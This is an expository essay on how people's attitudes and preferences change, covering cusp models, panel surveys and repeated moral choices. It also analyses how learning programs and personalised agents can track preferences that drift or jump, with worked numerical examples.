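Suppose a town plans to close a street to cars, and a resident's information is strongly against the plan, with a at −3. The evidence gradually becomes more favourable until a reaches 3, and then it turns back towards −3. This table gives her attitude along the way if her involvement is low (b = −3) or high (b = 3):

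| Information (a) | Low involvement | High involvement, evidence improving | High involvement, evidence worsening |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.82 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −1 | −0.32 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0.32 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

With low involvement, her attitude follows the evidence smoothly in both directions. With high involvement, she is still firmly against the plan when a is 1, and her attitude is about −1 just before a reaches 2. Past that point, the only solution is an attitude near 2, so she switches from opposing the plan to strongly favouring it. When the evidence worsens again, she stays in favour until a falls below −2. This dependence on where she started, called hysteresis, means that two equally involved neighbours with the same information can hold opposite views.

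A program tracking her attitude as the evidence improved would record a gradual rise from −2.10 to −1, then a sudden three-point change. It could not have predicted the size of that change from her earlier small ones.

### What would reveal a cusp

Researchers look for signs such as two clusters of answers with few in between, sudden jumps, and different switching points in each direction. In a version of the model with random noise, when a is 0, b is 3 and the noise variance is 1, answers cluster around 1.73 and −1.73. Answers near each of these values are about nine times as common as answers near 0.

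Finding two clusters of attitudes is weak evidence that people switch suddenly, because people who have disagreed since childhood would also form two clusters. It would be much better evidence if people switched at one point as the case for a position improved and at a different point as it worsened, but detecting this requires following the same people through both changes. One common way of fitting the cusp model uses a single survey, which measures each person only once and so cannot detect a switch.

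*Sudden Transitions in Attitudes* (van der Maas, Kolstein and van der Pligt, 2003) proposed two ways to test the model on attitudes. Researchers can derive a specific hypothesis about attitude change from each sign, so that several signs together support the model, or they can fit a noisy version of the cusp directly to data. Both are hard to do well. *Fitting the cusp catastrophe in R* (2009) reported that most applications of the cusp had been qualitative. *The cusp catastrophe model as cross-sectional and longitudinal mixture structural equation models* (2015) gave the difficulty of fitting and comparing such models as one reason they had not spread further. Sobkowicz adds that things like involvement are hard to quantify precisely.

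### Finding a cusp that isn't there

A widely used test for a cusp needs only two answers from each person. Researchers declare a cusp if the change between the answers depends significantly on both the cube of the first answer and either the information or the product of involvement and the first answer (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2014, *Cusp Catastrophe Polynomial Model*).

This rule can indicate a cusp even when attitudes never change. Suppose two sets of answers differ only through noise and correlate at 0.7. Many people whose first answers were extreme will answer closer to the middle the second time. The change then has a correlation of about −0.3 with the cube of the first answer, which is significant with 100 people. Information can also pass its part of the test. Among people who gave the same first answer, those with more favourable information will tend to answer higher the second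 time, because their first answer was probably below their true attitude.

A separate term for the first answer would absorb most of this effect, but the test's equation doesn't have one. Researchers often check whether the cusp model also predicts better than linear models that include such a term. That comparison should reveal the mistake, but the rule doesn't require it.

Chen and Chen's own method is also flexible, because when the equation has three solutions, one version of the method uses whichever is closest to the person's answer. With a at 0 and b at 3, answers of 1.5 and −1.5 both miss by only 0.23, so the model seems to fit people well even though it couldn't predict which side they would take.

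Choosing a model's parameters to match the data causes a similar problem. In *Quantitative Agent Based Model of Opinion Dynamics*, Sobkowicz (2016) fitted a model that borrows from catastrophe theory to ten years of Polish party support. The model reproduced the sudden rise of new parties in 2015. He reports that it also predicted support for the main parties before that October's election, which is better evidence than the fit. But party totals don't show whether individual voters changed their minds suddenly.

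His earlier work on Polish internet forums does concern individuals. Only 15 of more than 6,400 participants changed their party preference in two years, although their emotions varied a lot and they argued mostly with opponents. The cusp model predicts this for agitated people whose information hasn't yet reached the switching point, but the result would be the same if people who argue about politics online just don't change parties.

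Network models suggest why strong attitudes might resist change and then give way. *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues, 2017) treats an attitude as a network of beliefs, feelings and other reactions that influence one another. Its connectivity hypothesis is that stronger attitudes have more tightly connected networks. Suppose a voter likes a politician, thinks he is honest and is proud of having voted for him. These reactions support one another, so one scandal may change none of them. But once she stops believing he is honest, the others may quickly change too. The network account makes a cusp plausible but doesn't show how often attitudes have one. Van der Maas writes in *Cascading transitions in psych-social systems* that researchers still lack mathematical models that explain tipping points such as quitting smoking or becoming radicalised.

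### Lasting and temporary change

Panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly, give more direct evidence about how attitudes change. According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), the distribution of opinions in a country is very stable over time, but individuals often change their answers. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people don't have consistent opinions on policy and put together an answer when asked. On that view, much of the change in their answers is random.

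*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two models of how people's attitudes change between interviews. In the active updating model, a person starts from her last answer and adds whatever has influenced her since, so changes last. In the settled dispositions model, she has a fixed baseline, and any move away from it is temporary.

Three interviews are enough to tell these models apart in principle. Suppose a woman rates her support for a policy at 30 in 2008 and 60 in 2010. If she updates, the best prediction for 2012 is 60. If she has a fixed baseline, both earlier answers are equally good clues to it, and the best prediction is their average, 45. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimate

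third answer ≈ constant + k × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

where k measures how predictable the third answer is and φ is the share of the weight that goes to the second answer. A φ of 0.5 fits settled dispositions, and a φ closer to 1 means that at least some people made lasting changes.

They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed American adults three times over four years. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and most of the others showed only weak signs. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and in public behaviour such as churchgoing than in private attitudes. Gay rights was an exception among political issues, at a time when leading politicians were also changing their positions.

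In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) then fitted both models to all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They analysed each question separately in each of three panels, which gave 536 datasets. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Among the questions asked in all three panels, the settled model fitted better every time for 69, and the updating model for only three, which asked about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun result is reassuring about the method, since people usually keep a gun at home once they have bought it.

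People with a settled disposition can still give answers that vary widely. Someone with a baseline of 50 who answers 20, 80 and 50 fits the settled model. The method also can't separate temporary changes of mind from noise. If one person is angry for a week after reading a news story and another misreads the question, both their answers move away from their baselines and then return. *Group Differences in Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (2023) adds that vague wording and ambiguous answer options can make people's answers inconsistent, so not all of the noise comes from carelessness.

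### Slow drift is hard to see

Kiley concludes in *Nobody (really) changes* that lasting change in any kind of attitude is extremely rare among American adults. That is probably too strong, because Kiley's methods are poor at detecting small lasting changes in many people.

Suppose attitudes have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale. Also suppose that each person's attitude shifts permanently up or down between interviews, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that each answer includes noise with a standard deviation of 15 points. Although nobody has a fixed baseline, φ would be only 0.54, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.5 that settled dispositions would give. After ten intervals, or 20 years, people would typically be about 16 points from where they began.

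If everyone moved the same distance in the same direction, that wouldn't show up in φ either, because the constant in the formula would absorb it. The opposite error can also occur, because a few people who make large, lasting changes can raise φ for the whole sample.

Longer panels should be better at detecting drift. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panels and argues that the earlier conclusion from short panels conflicts with growing evidence of change after major life transitions. It allows for both a lasting influence from early life and continued change later.

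In *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025) acknowledge that earlier studies, including Vaisey's own, couldn't tell a small change in many people from a large change in a few. In an earlier version of the paper, Vaisey and Keskintürk (2024) suggest simulating many populations that differ in how many people change, which people change, and by how much, then checking which populations would produce answers like the real ones. Several very different populations may match, in which case researchers can't tell from the survey whether people drifted or jumped.

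The panels therefore support the claim that underlying preferences move slowly, at least for political and social attitudes over two to four years, and don't justify treating each new answer as the person's new preference. If the woman who said 30 and then 60 has a fixed baseline, a learner that took her second answer as her preference would be off by 15 points on average.

### Repeated moral choices

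In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) also asked people the same moral questions days apart. Participants decided which of two invented patients should receive a kidney, making 60 such decisions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases came up in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the cases harder to recognise.

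When nearly everyone agreed about a case, individuals almost always gave the same answer each time. For the three controversial cases in the larger study, which analysed 52 people, 12% to 14% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. In the smaller study, with 19 people, 5% to 10% did. The paper's summary gives a higher range of 10% to 18%. Only five of the 52 people answered all six cases the same way every time.

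If the rate were 14% and each answer were independent, two of a person's answers to the same case would differ 24% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues found better support for the idea that people change their answers when the choice is close than for haste or slips of the hand. They estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as the years of life a patient would gain, then calculated a score for each patient. The closer the two patients' scores were, the less stable the person's answers tended to be, with a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability in the controversial cases. Haste doesn't seem to be the reason, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging between 11 and 14 seconds compared with 9 or 10. Slips of the hand are also unlikely, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less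 than 2% of the time.

This looks more like noise around a balanced judgement than like a cusp. In the cusp model, a highly involved person with evenly balanced information would stay on the side she was already on. But nobody measured how involved these participants were, and they may not have been highly involved, since the patients were imaginary.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, 6% to 20% of answers to a repeated case differed from the person's usual choice, and the share was higher when the case involved more trade-offs. People who used more of the patients' features in their decisions were also less consistent.

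Keswani and colleagues then trained a simple model on each person's answers from each session and measured how well the models agreed. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but only weakly (correlation −0.12). If lasting changes had caused most of the inconsistency, it should have built up more clearly, though two weeks is a short time for that.

Participants changed in different ways. Those who answered the repeated cases consistently tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be fatigue, in which case the earlier answers are the better guide, or the gradual formation of a preference, in which case the later ones are. They recommend also asking people for their reasons, because choices alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

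Another 153 people were inconsistent both in their answers and in the models fitted to those answers. Keswani and colleagues say these people significantly changed how much importance they gave different features, but acknowledge that some of the changes may be random. Their measure adds up the squared changes from one session to the next, so it cannot fall over time. Someone whose answers were only noisy would therefore also appear to move further and further from where she began.

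These people were much harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for them than for the most stable group. When Keswani and colleagues trained the network on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors also increased with time in three of four comparisons, so this group's choices may reflect some real drift as well as noise.

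### Individual shifts after persuasion

Persuasion experiments add a known influence and a comparison group. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, by Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, reports two randomised experiments with five opinion pieces. The pieces moved readers' views on the issue by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month. Views on other issues hardly changed.

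This average, too, could hide a few large shifts. The effects differed little between Democrats and Republicans, but that doesn't rule out large differences between individuals within each party. Experiments in which a language model argues with people have the same limitation if they report only average shifts.

The timing of a change can also be misleading. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024), people searched for information on debated topics, and most of the change in their attitudes came during the first query. They may have given more weight to what they read first. They may also have guessed that the researchers expected them to change their minds, and done so straight away.

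*Network-Normative Belief Updating in High-Dimensional Ideological Space* (2026) analyzes data from people in the United Kingdom who used a slider to give their views on ten issues, such as immigration and climate change, and did so again about two days later. Some saw opinion polls in between. The individual shifts followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the normal distribution.

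On a 100-point scale, the fitted curve puts half of all shifts below about 6 points. About 3% are larger than 30 points, twice as many as in a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. About 1 in 300 are larger than 50 points, compared with 1 in 20,000 in the normal distribution. So most people's answers barely moved, and large shifts were rare, though much more common than a model of uniformly small steps would predict.

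These long tails could appear even if nobody's underlying preference jumped. If most people place the slider carefully and a few carelessly, the combined shifts will also have a sharp peak and long tails. Because each person answered only twice, the data can't show whether someone who moved 50 points stayed there.

*HorizonBench* (2026) collected longer records from about 160 people, who rated the same 52 preferences in seven surveys and forecast their later ratings. Seven ratings can show whether a large shift lasts. But 87% of participants reported working in data annotation or AI training, so they may be unusually practised at giving consistent ratings.

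## Learners that track a changing preference

If someone moves a slider by 50 points, she may have changed her mind or been careless. A program that learns from her answers has to choose how far to move its estimate of her preference toward the new answer before it can tell which happened. The simplest rule is to move the estimate the same fraction of the way every time.

### Step size, lag and noise

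Suppose a woman has a preferred level of formality on a scale from 0 to 10, and each of her corrections shows that level plus some random noise. After a correction y, the learner updates its estimate m by

m ← m + k(y − m)

The step size k works like the weight of advice, with the correction as the advice. If her preference jumps, each correction leaves a fraction 1 − k of the gap that remained before it. With k at 10%, the learner needs 22 corrections to close nine tenths of the gap, because 0.9²² is about 0.098. With k at 50%, it needs 4.

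The faster learner also follows the noise more closely. If the noise is independent from one correction to the next, the share of its variance that ends up in the estimate is k/(2 − k), which is about 5% for the 10% learner and 33% for the 50% learner.

If her preference drifts steadily by d per round, the learner's lag just before each update settles at d/k, where k is the fraction of the gap it closes per update. With a drift of 0.01, the 10% learner lags by 0.1, because closing a tenth of that gap makes up the 0.01 it loses each round. The 50% learner lags by 0.02.

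The better choice of k therefore depends on how often her preference jumps and how far. Suppose it occasionally jumps by 2 points in a random direction and otherwise stays put, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Each jump adds about 16 more to the 10% learner's total squared error than to the 50% learner's, but noise adds 0.07 more to the 50% learner's total in every round. The 10% learner has the lower total if jumps are more than about 220 corrections apart, which is 11 days for someone who corrects 20 drafts a day. For jumps of 1 point, the threshold is about 56 corrections.

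A learner can run two rules at once and give more weight to whichever has predicted better. *Jev-DLC* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) does this for users who either accept a program's choice or replace it with another. One rule counts how often the user has picked each option and also adjusts to individual corrections, while the other only adjusts to corrections. A rule loses weight when it predicts wrongly, but the learner always gives a little weight back so that neither rule is permanently excluded.

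They tested the learner on the film tags that 92 people had chosen from a list of 15, using the recorded tags as feedback. It predicted 44.8% of the tags correctly, averaged over users, compared with 39.4% for the same program without learning. However, a simple count of each person's earlier tags predicted 43.7% correctly. In simulated data where part of the preference shifted, the learner was right 23.1% of the time and the program without learning was right 24.0% of the time, a difference of about five decisions in 512. The learner also did slightly worse than the program without learning when the simulated feedback was noisy. These results suggest that the learner picks up people's habits, but not that it follows changes in them.

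### Allowing for jumps

A learner can also work out its step size from an assumption about how preferences change. Suppose it knows that the woman's preferred formality was exactly 4, assumes that it has since drifted with a standard deviation of 0.1, and assumes that her corrections have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. She then corrects a draft to 6, an observed shift of 2. Under these assumptions, the best estimate moves by

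0.1² / (0.1² + 0.5²) = 3.8%

of the shift, or 0.08. A shift of 2 is almost four standard deviations from what the model expects, but the model moves the same 3.8% for any shift. It has only drift and noise to explain what it sees, and noise is much the likelier explanation.

A change-point model allows the preference to jump to a new value. Suppose the learner assigns a 5% probability to a jump in her preference, and the size of a jump has a standard deviation of 2. An observed shift of 2 is about 340 times as likely after a jump as without one. Since the initial odds were 19 to 1 against a jump, this raises its probability to 95%. The learner's estimate then moves by about 1.8, averaged over the two possibilities.

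| Observed shift | Movement with slow drift only | Probability of a jump | Movement with jumps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 7% | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.06 | 43% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 95% | 1.79 |

If a learner allows for jumps, a shift of 2 moves its estimate about 17 times as far as a shift of 1, which no fixed step size can do. Over many rounds, the learner also has to estimate when the last jump happened so that it can discount earlier corrections.

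The result depends a good deal on the assumed frequency of jumps. If the learner assumed that jumps happened once in 1,000 corrections, the same shift of 2 would move its estimate only about 0.5. To set this frequency, designers would need to know how often individual people jump, which they can't learn from averages over many people.

### What the guarantees limit

Mathematical guarantees for these learners usually weaken as the preference changes more, but papers measure that change in different ways. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) uses path length, the total distance the preference moves. Its program summarises product reviews for a shopper and learns from her scores which topics she cares about. The program represents her preference as weights that add up to 1, and the path length V is the sum of all the absolute changes in those weights.

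Suppose a shopper at first cares only about durability and later only about price. Her weight on durability falls from 1 to 0 and her weight on price rises from 0 to 1, so the path length is 2, whether she switches overnight or in 100 steps of 0.02 each.

For a learner with a fixed step size η, Roy and colleagues' theorem gives

total regret ≤ [L + (1 + L)(1 − Kδ)V]/η + c²ηT/2 + 2cKδT

where K is the number of topics, δ is the smallest weight that the learner's estimate can give to a topic, L is log(1/δ), c is the largest possible size of the feedback and T is the number of rounds. A larger η makes the first term smaller and the second larger, which is the same trade-off between lag and noise as before.

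With ten topics, δ at 0.001, c at 1 and the best step size for each case, the average regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 0.057 if the preference never changes and 0.087 if its path length is 2. If the preference instead moves back and forth by 0.002 every round, it stays in nearly the same place, but its path length is 20 and the bound rises to 0.20. In practice, this shopper would be easier to serve than one who reverses her priorities, so path length can be a misleading measure of difficulty.

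This regret compares how the learner's weights and the shopper's true weights would have scored on the feedback received. Roy and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure how close the two sets of weights are, so they also ran a simulation in which the true preference moved gradually from one topic to another. The learner followed the change with a lag. It recovered less well when it always showed the sentences it rated highest than when it chose with some randomness. Someone who sees only sentences about durability can't show that she now cares about price, much as the participants in the fruit experiment never found out that they underrated a fruit they avoided.

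Other guarantees depend on how many switches there are, whatever their size. The shopper who changes overnight switches only once and so is easy to track by that measure, while the one who takes 100 small steps is hard to track. A variation budget is a limit on the path length, and the learner knows this limit in advance. None of these measures requires each step to be small.

The coactive guarantee weakens when the utility function changes. Suppose earlier corrections have given formality a weight of 10 in the preference perceptron, and each new correction changes that weight by 0.5. If the woman comes to dislike formality, the perceptron needs 20 corrections to bring the weight down to zero. Each of these corrections improves the draft by her new standard but makes it worse by her old one.

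We can repair the proof by measuring each improvement against the weights she held at the time, instead of one fixed w∗, and adding a cost for each change in them. If P is the path length of her weights, measured as ordinary distance, and their length never exceeds ‖w∗‖, the bound without slack becomes

average regret ≤ 2R(‖w∗‖ + P) / (α√T)

One large jump weakens the regret bound much less than small steps that never stop. With R and ‖w∗‖ at 1, α at 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the original bound was 0.04. One complete reversal of her weights has a path length P of 2 and raises the bound to 0.12. But if her weights turn steadily by 0.01 per round, reversing her taste about every 314 rounds, P is 100 and the bound is about 4, which is useless because regret can't exceed 2.

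### Giving recent answers more weight

The fixed-fraction learner takes a weighted average of all past corrections. With a step size of 10%, each correction counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to training a language model. It starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the response that people preferred in each pair. Ordinary DPO gives every pair the same weight, even if the preference is outdated. The paper's version multiplies a pair's weight by a factor γ for each time step since someone made the comparison. With γ at 0.95, a pair that is 14 steps old counts about half as much as a new one.

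The guarantee assumes a known upper limit B on how much the ideal model's weights change in total. The regret is then at most proportional to d√B/n^¼, ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. Halving this bound on the regret takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for the usual guarantees that assume a fixed preference.

The recommended discount is

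γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

and it depends on the budget but not on how the movement is spread over time. In one of their simulations, eight weights turn gradually from one set of values to another over 33 of 100 steps, with a path length of about 3.1. A sudden jump between the same two sets would have a path length of about 2.8. The formula gives a γ of about 0.94 in both cases.

Son and colleagues tested sudden changes with 10,000 pairs of responses spread over 100 time steps. One reward model (a program that scores responses) picked the preferred response before the change, and a different one picked it afterwards. They varied when the change came and the share of pairs on which the two models disagreed. When the change came late and the models disagreed on most pairs, the weighted method predicted the new preferences more accurately than methods that weight all pairs equally, by up to 20 percentage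 points. When the models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, the weighted method did about as well as ordinary DPO.

The weights explain most of this. If the preference changes at step 81, only 20% of the data reflects the new preference. With γ at 0.95, that data receives about 65% of the total weight, so the new preference counts for more than the old one.

One simulation of gradual change blended survey answers from the United States step by step into answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil. The weighted method was right more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for the equal-weight methods. Adding the date to the model's input made no meaningful difference. In another simulation, the standard for a good response moved gradually from helpfulness to safety, and the weighted method's advantage was more than 10 percentage points.

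These tests made the task easier than it would be with people. Programs supplied the labels in the reward-model tests, so they were probably much more consistent than human labels. That may be why discounting did no harm when nothing changed, even though a γ of 0.95 reduces the information in 100 steps to about what 39 would contain. In a further test with sudden changes, Son and colleagues set γ using the date of the change, which a real tracker wouldn't know.

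### Questions before acting and corrections afterwards

A tracker can also ask the user what she wants. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built an agent that keeps written notes on each user's preferences. If a request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, the agent asks a question before acting. If it does the wrong thing, the user corrects it, and the agent adds a note or rewrites an old one.

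Their guarantee assumes that the preference switches at most K times in T rounds and stays constant in between. It also assumes that a fraction γ of the rounds are ambiguous (this γ has nothing to do with the discount above), and that the agent asks up to k questions in each of them, with each question dividing the possibilities evenly between m answers. The expected number of mistakes is then at most proportional to

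K + γT/mᵏ

If the preference switches 5 times in 1,000 rounds, 20% of the rounds are ambiguous, and there are two questions with four possible answers each, the limit is 5 + 200/16 = 17.5, up to a constant factor. An agent that asks questions but never receives corrections has no such limit, because it may keep acting on its old notes indefinitely after a switch.

The first term allows about one mistake per switch, which holds only if a single correction reveals everything that has changed. If the woman starts a new job and changes her mind about length, formality and greetings, the agent may need a separate correction for each. The theory also assumes that corrections are right. An agent that rewrites its notes after every mistake will also rewrite them when she clicks the wrong button.

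Liang and colleagues tested the agent with simulated users. In the household task, it had to fetch or place objects for 40 users, each played by a language model with a written description of the user's tastes. In the shopping task, it chose products for 20 users, with a language model answering its questions and a fixed set of rules judging its choices. After the agent had learned one set of preferences, the researchers replaced each user's description with a new one and let the agent learn again. This table shows its success rates in the tests after each round of learning, when it received no feedback:

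| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household task, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the preference changed than one with no memory. Liang and colleagues report that it had stopped asking because its notes seemed to already contain the answer. Most of the improvement in that task came from corrections. Adding questions raised the success rate by only half a percentage point, which could be due to chance, compared with 3.4 points in the shopping task.

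We shouldn't read much into the differences between the columns for the two periods. Even the agent without memory improved by 12.5 points in the household task, so the new preferences may have been easier to guess. The rates after the change are far below what one mistake per switch would produce, probably because each new description changed many preferences at once.

### Questions based on outdated answers

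In active learning, the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers. This saves time if those answers are still valid. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens if they aren't, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They simulated 50 people for each condition. Each simulated person compared pairs of cases by a weighted sum of features, as someone might compare two patients who need a kidney, and changed their weights once, after roughly 10, 20 or 30 of up to 50 comparisons.

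Preferences changed in four ways. Some people kept only their most important feature, and others kept only one feature chosen at random. Some went from using one feature to using all of them, and others switched to a completely new set of weights. The researchers compared two active methods against choosing questions at random.

Before the change, the active methods were always more accurate than random questions. With five features, the better active method usually recovered well. It overtook random questions again within about 10 comparisons when people dropped all but their most important feature early on, and took up to 20 after a complete switch. But with ten features and a later change, both active methods often only matched random questions or did worse for the rest of the simulation.

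The learner gave every answer equal weight, however old, under all three methods of choosing questions. If the preference changed at comparison 30, 29 of the 50 answers collected by the end were out of date. This hurt all three methods, but the active ones also chose new questions to suit the old preferences. Giving recent answers more weight might help with both problems, though this study didn't test it.

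In the simulations, the advantage of active learning also depended on the source of people's inconsistency, as well as the amount. When people had fixed weights but sometimes answered a close question inconsistently, the better active method still beat random questions. When their weights varied around a fixed average from one question to the next, active learning lost nearly all of its advantage.

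### Changing standards among human evaluators

In all of these tests, the researchers decided when and how the preference would change. Evidence from people is harder to interpret because nobody knows what they really wanted at each moment. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recordings of 50 people who watched a computer agent learn three games and continuously scored its behaviour from −1 to 1. They scored a bowling game for five minutes, and a treasure hunt and hide and seek for ten minutes each.

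Ji and Chen suspected that people's standards changed as the agent improved. Someone might reward the agent for exploring at first but penalise it for exploring later, because she now expects it to head for the treasure. They found nearly identical moments, at least 100 time steps apart, that the same person had scored very differently. But inattention or slow reactions could also produce these differences, and they didn't measure how much scores would vary if people saw the same clip twice in a row.

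Ji and Chen then compared the agent's behaviour only within windows of ten consecutive scores, or five seconds, assuming that a person's standard hardly changes in that time. Each window gives 45 pairs. If two scores differed by less than 5% of the range, the learner treated them as equal. They used these comparisons to keep training the agent after the people had left. With the 15 people who had done best on a cognitive test, this worked better in all three games than learning directly from the scores, but with all 50 people it did slightly worse in the treasure hunt.

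Removing the short windows noticeably reduced performance. This is better evidence of changing standards than the differing scores are, because independent noise would affect a comparison across several minutes no more than one across five seconds. The cause could still be a passing mood or growing boredom rather than a lasting change in what people wanted.

Short windows handle some changes better than others. If a person becomes stricter and lowers all her scores by 0.3, the comparisons within each window stay the same. But if she first prefers exploration and later prefers the opposite, the early windows contradict the late ones, and the learner gives both equal weight. Ji and Chen originally suspected this second kind of change, and a tracker would still have to discount the early windows to follow it.

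The best results came from training a separate model on each person's scores and averaging the models' votes. In two of the games, this beat rewards designed by experts. Combining people's judgments probably helped because they all wanted the agent to do well at the same game, and it may not help when people want different things. In their later kidney experiment with 404 people, Keswani and colleagues found that one language model trained on everyone's answers predicted individuals' answers less accurately than models trained on each person separately.

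### What a large correction means

Suppose the woman's emails usually have a formality of 4, and she corrects one draft to 6. The change-point model above would conclude that her preference has probably jumped, but only because it considers nothing except drift, noise and jumps. There are at least four possible reasons for the correction, and they call for different responses:

| Reason | What the learner should do | What her later corrections would show |
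|---|---|---|
| Error, such as choosing the wrong template | Ignore it | A return to 4 |
| New context, such as a first email to the dean | Keep both levels and record when each applies | 6 for the dean and 4 for everyone else |
| Outside influence, such as a remark by a colleague | Find out whether she wants to keep the change | 6 for a while, and perhaps for good |
| Change of mind | Replace the old level | 6 from now on |

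The correction is the same size in every case. Suppose the model also allows a 5% chance of an error, with errors spread as widely as jumps. The observed shift of 2 then fits an error as well as it fits a jump, so the learner gives each about a 49% chance and moves its estimate by 0.92. That is about 0.9 too far if she made an error and 1.1 too little if she changed her mind.

The learner could wait for more corrections. If the next one is also at 6, the probability that her preference has jumped rises above 95% in this model. But the model doesn't include contexts, so if both emails were to the dean, the learner would wrongly change the style of her emails to friends. If she has changed her mind, waiting also means she has to correct another draft.

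A person who permanently adopts a colleague's taste will correct drafts just like someone who arrived at it alone, so more corrections may never distinguish outside influence from a change of mind. The influence might even come from the program's own earlier drafts, as in the loop where those drafts gradually pulled a user's preference towards them. How the program should respond depends partly on which of the user's preferences it should serve. Son and colleagues prioritize the most recent ones and acknowledge that other goals are possible.

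Asking the user can supply information that a correction lacks. In an example from Liang and colleagues, an agent has learned that a user called Kate likes Coke, and brings her one when she is sleepy. She tells it that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, so the agent can keep its note about Coke and add an exception. If she had only swapped the drink, the agent might have concluded that she no longer liked Coke. The next day she is sleepy again and the agent brings tea, but she now wants coffee, so this time the agent should change its note about tea.

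A question is most useful when two explanations of a correction are about equally likely and call for different actions. An agent that asks only when its notes are incomplete will miss many of these cases, because a surprising correction often means that complete notes are out of date. It would do better to ask after the correction, and to ask "When should I write like this?" instead of "Do you now prefer formal emails?", which suggests an answer.

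Her answer is still only a stated preference. People in the choice-blindness experiments gave reasons for choices they had never made, and someone influenced by a colleague may sincerely say that she changed her mind on her own. If she doesn't know yet, or leaves the conflict between her old and new emails unresolved, the program can try the new level in similar emails and see whether she corrects it again.
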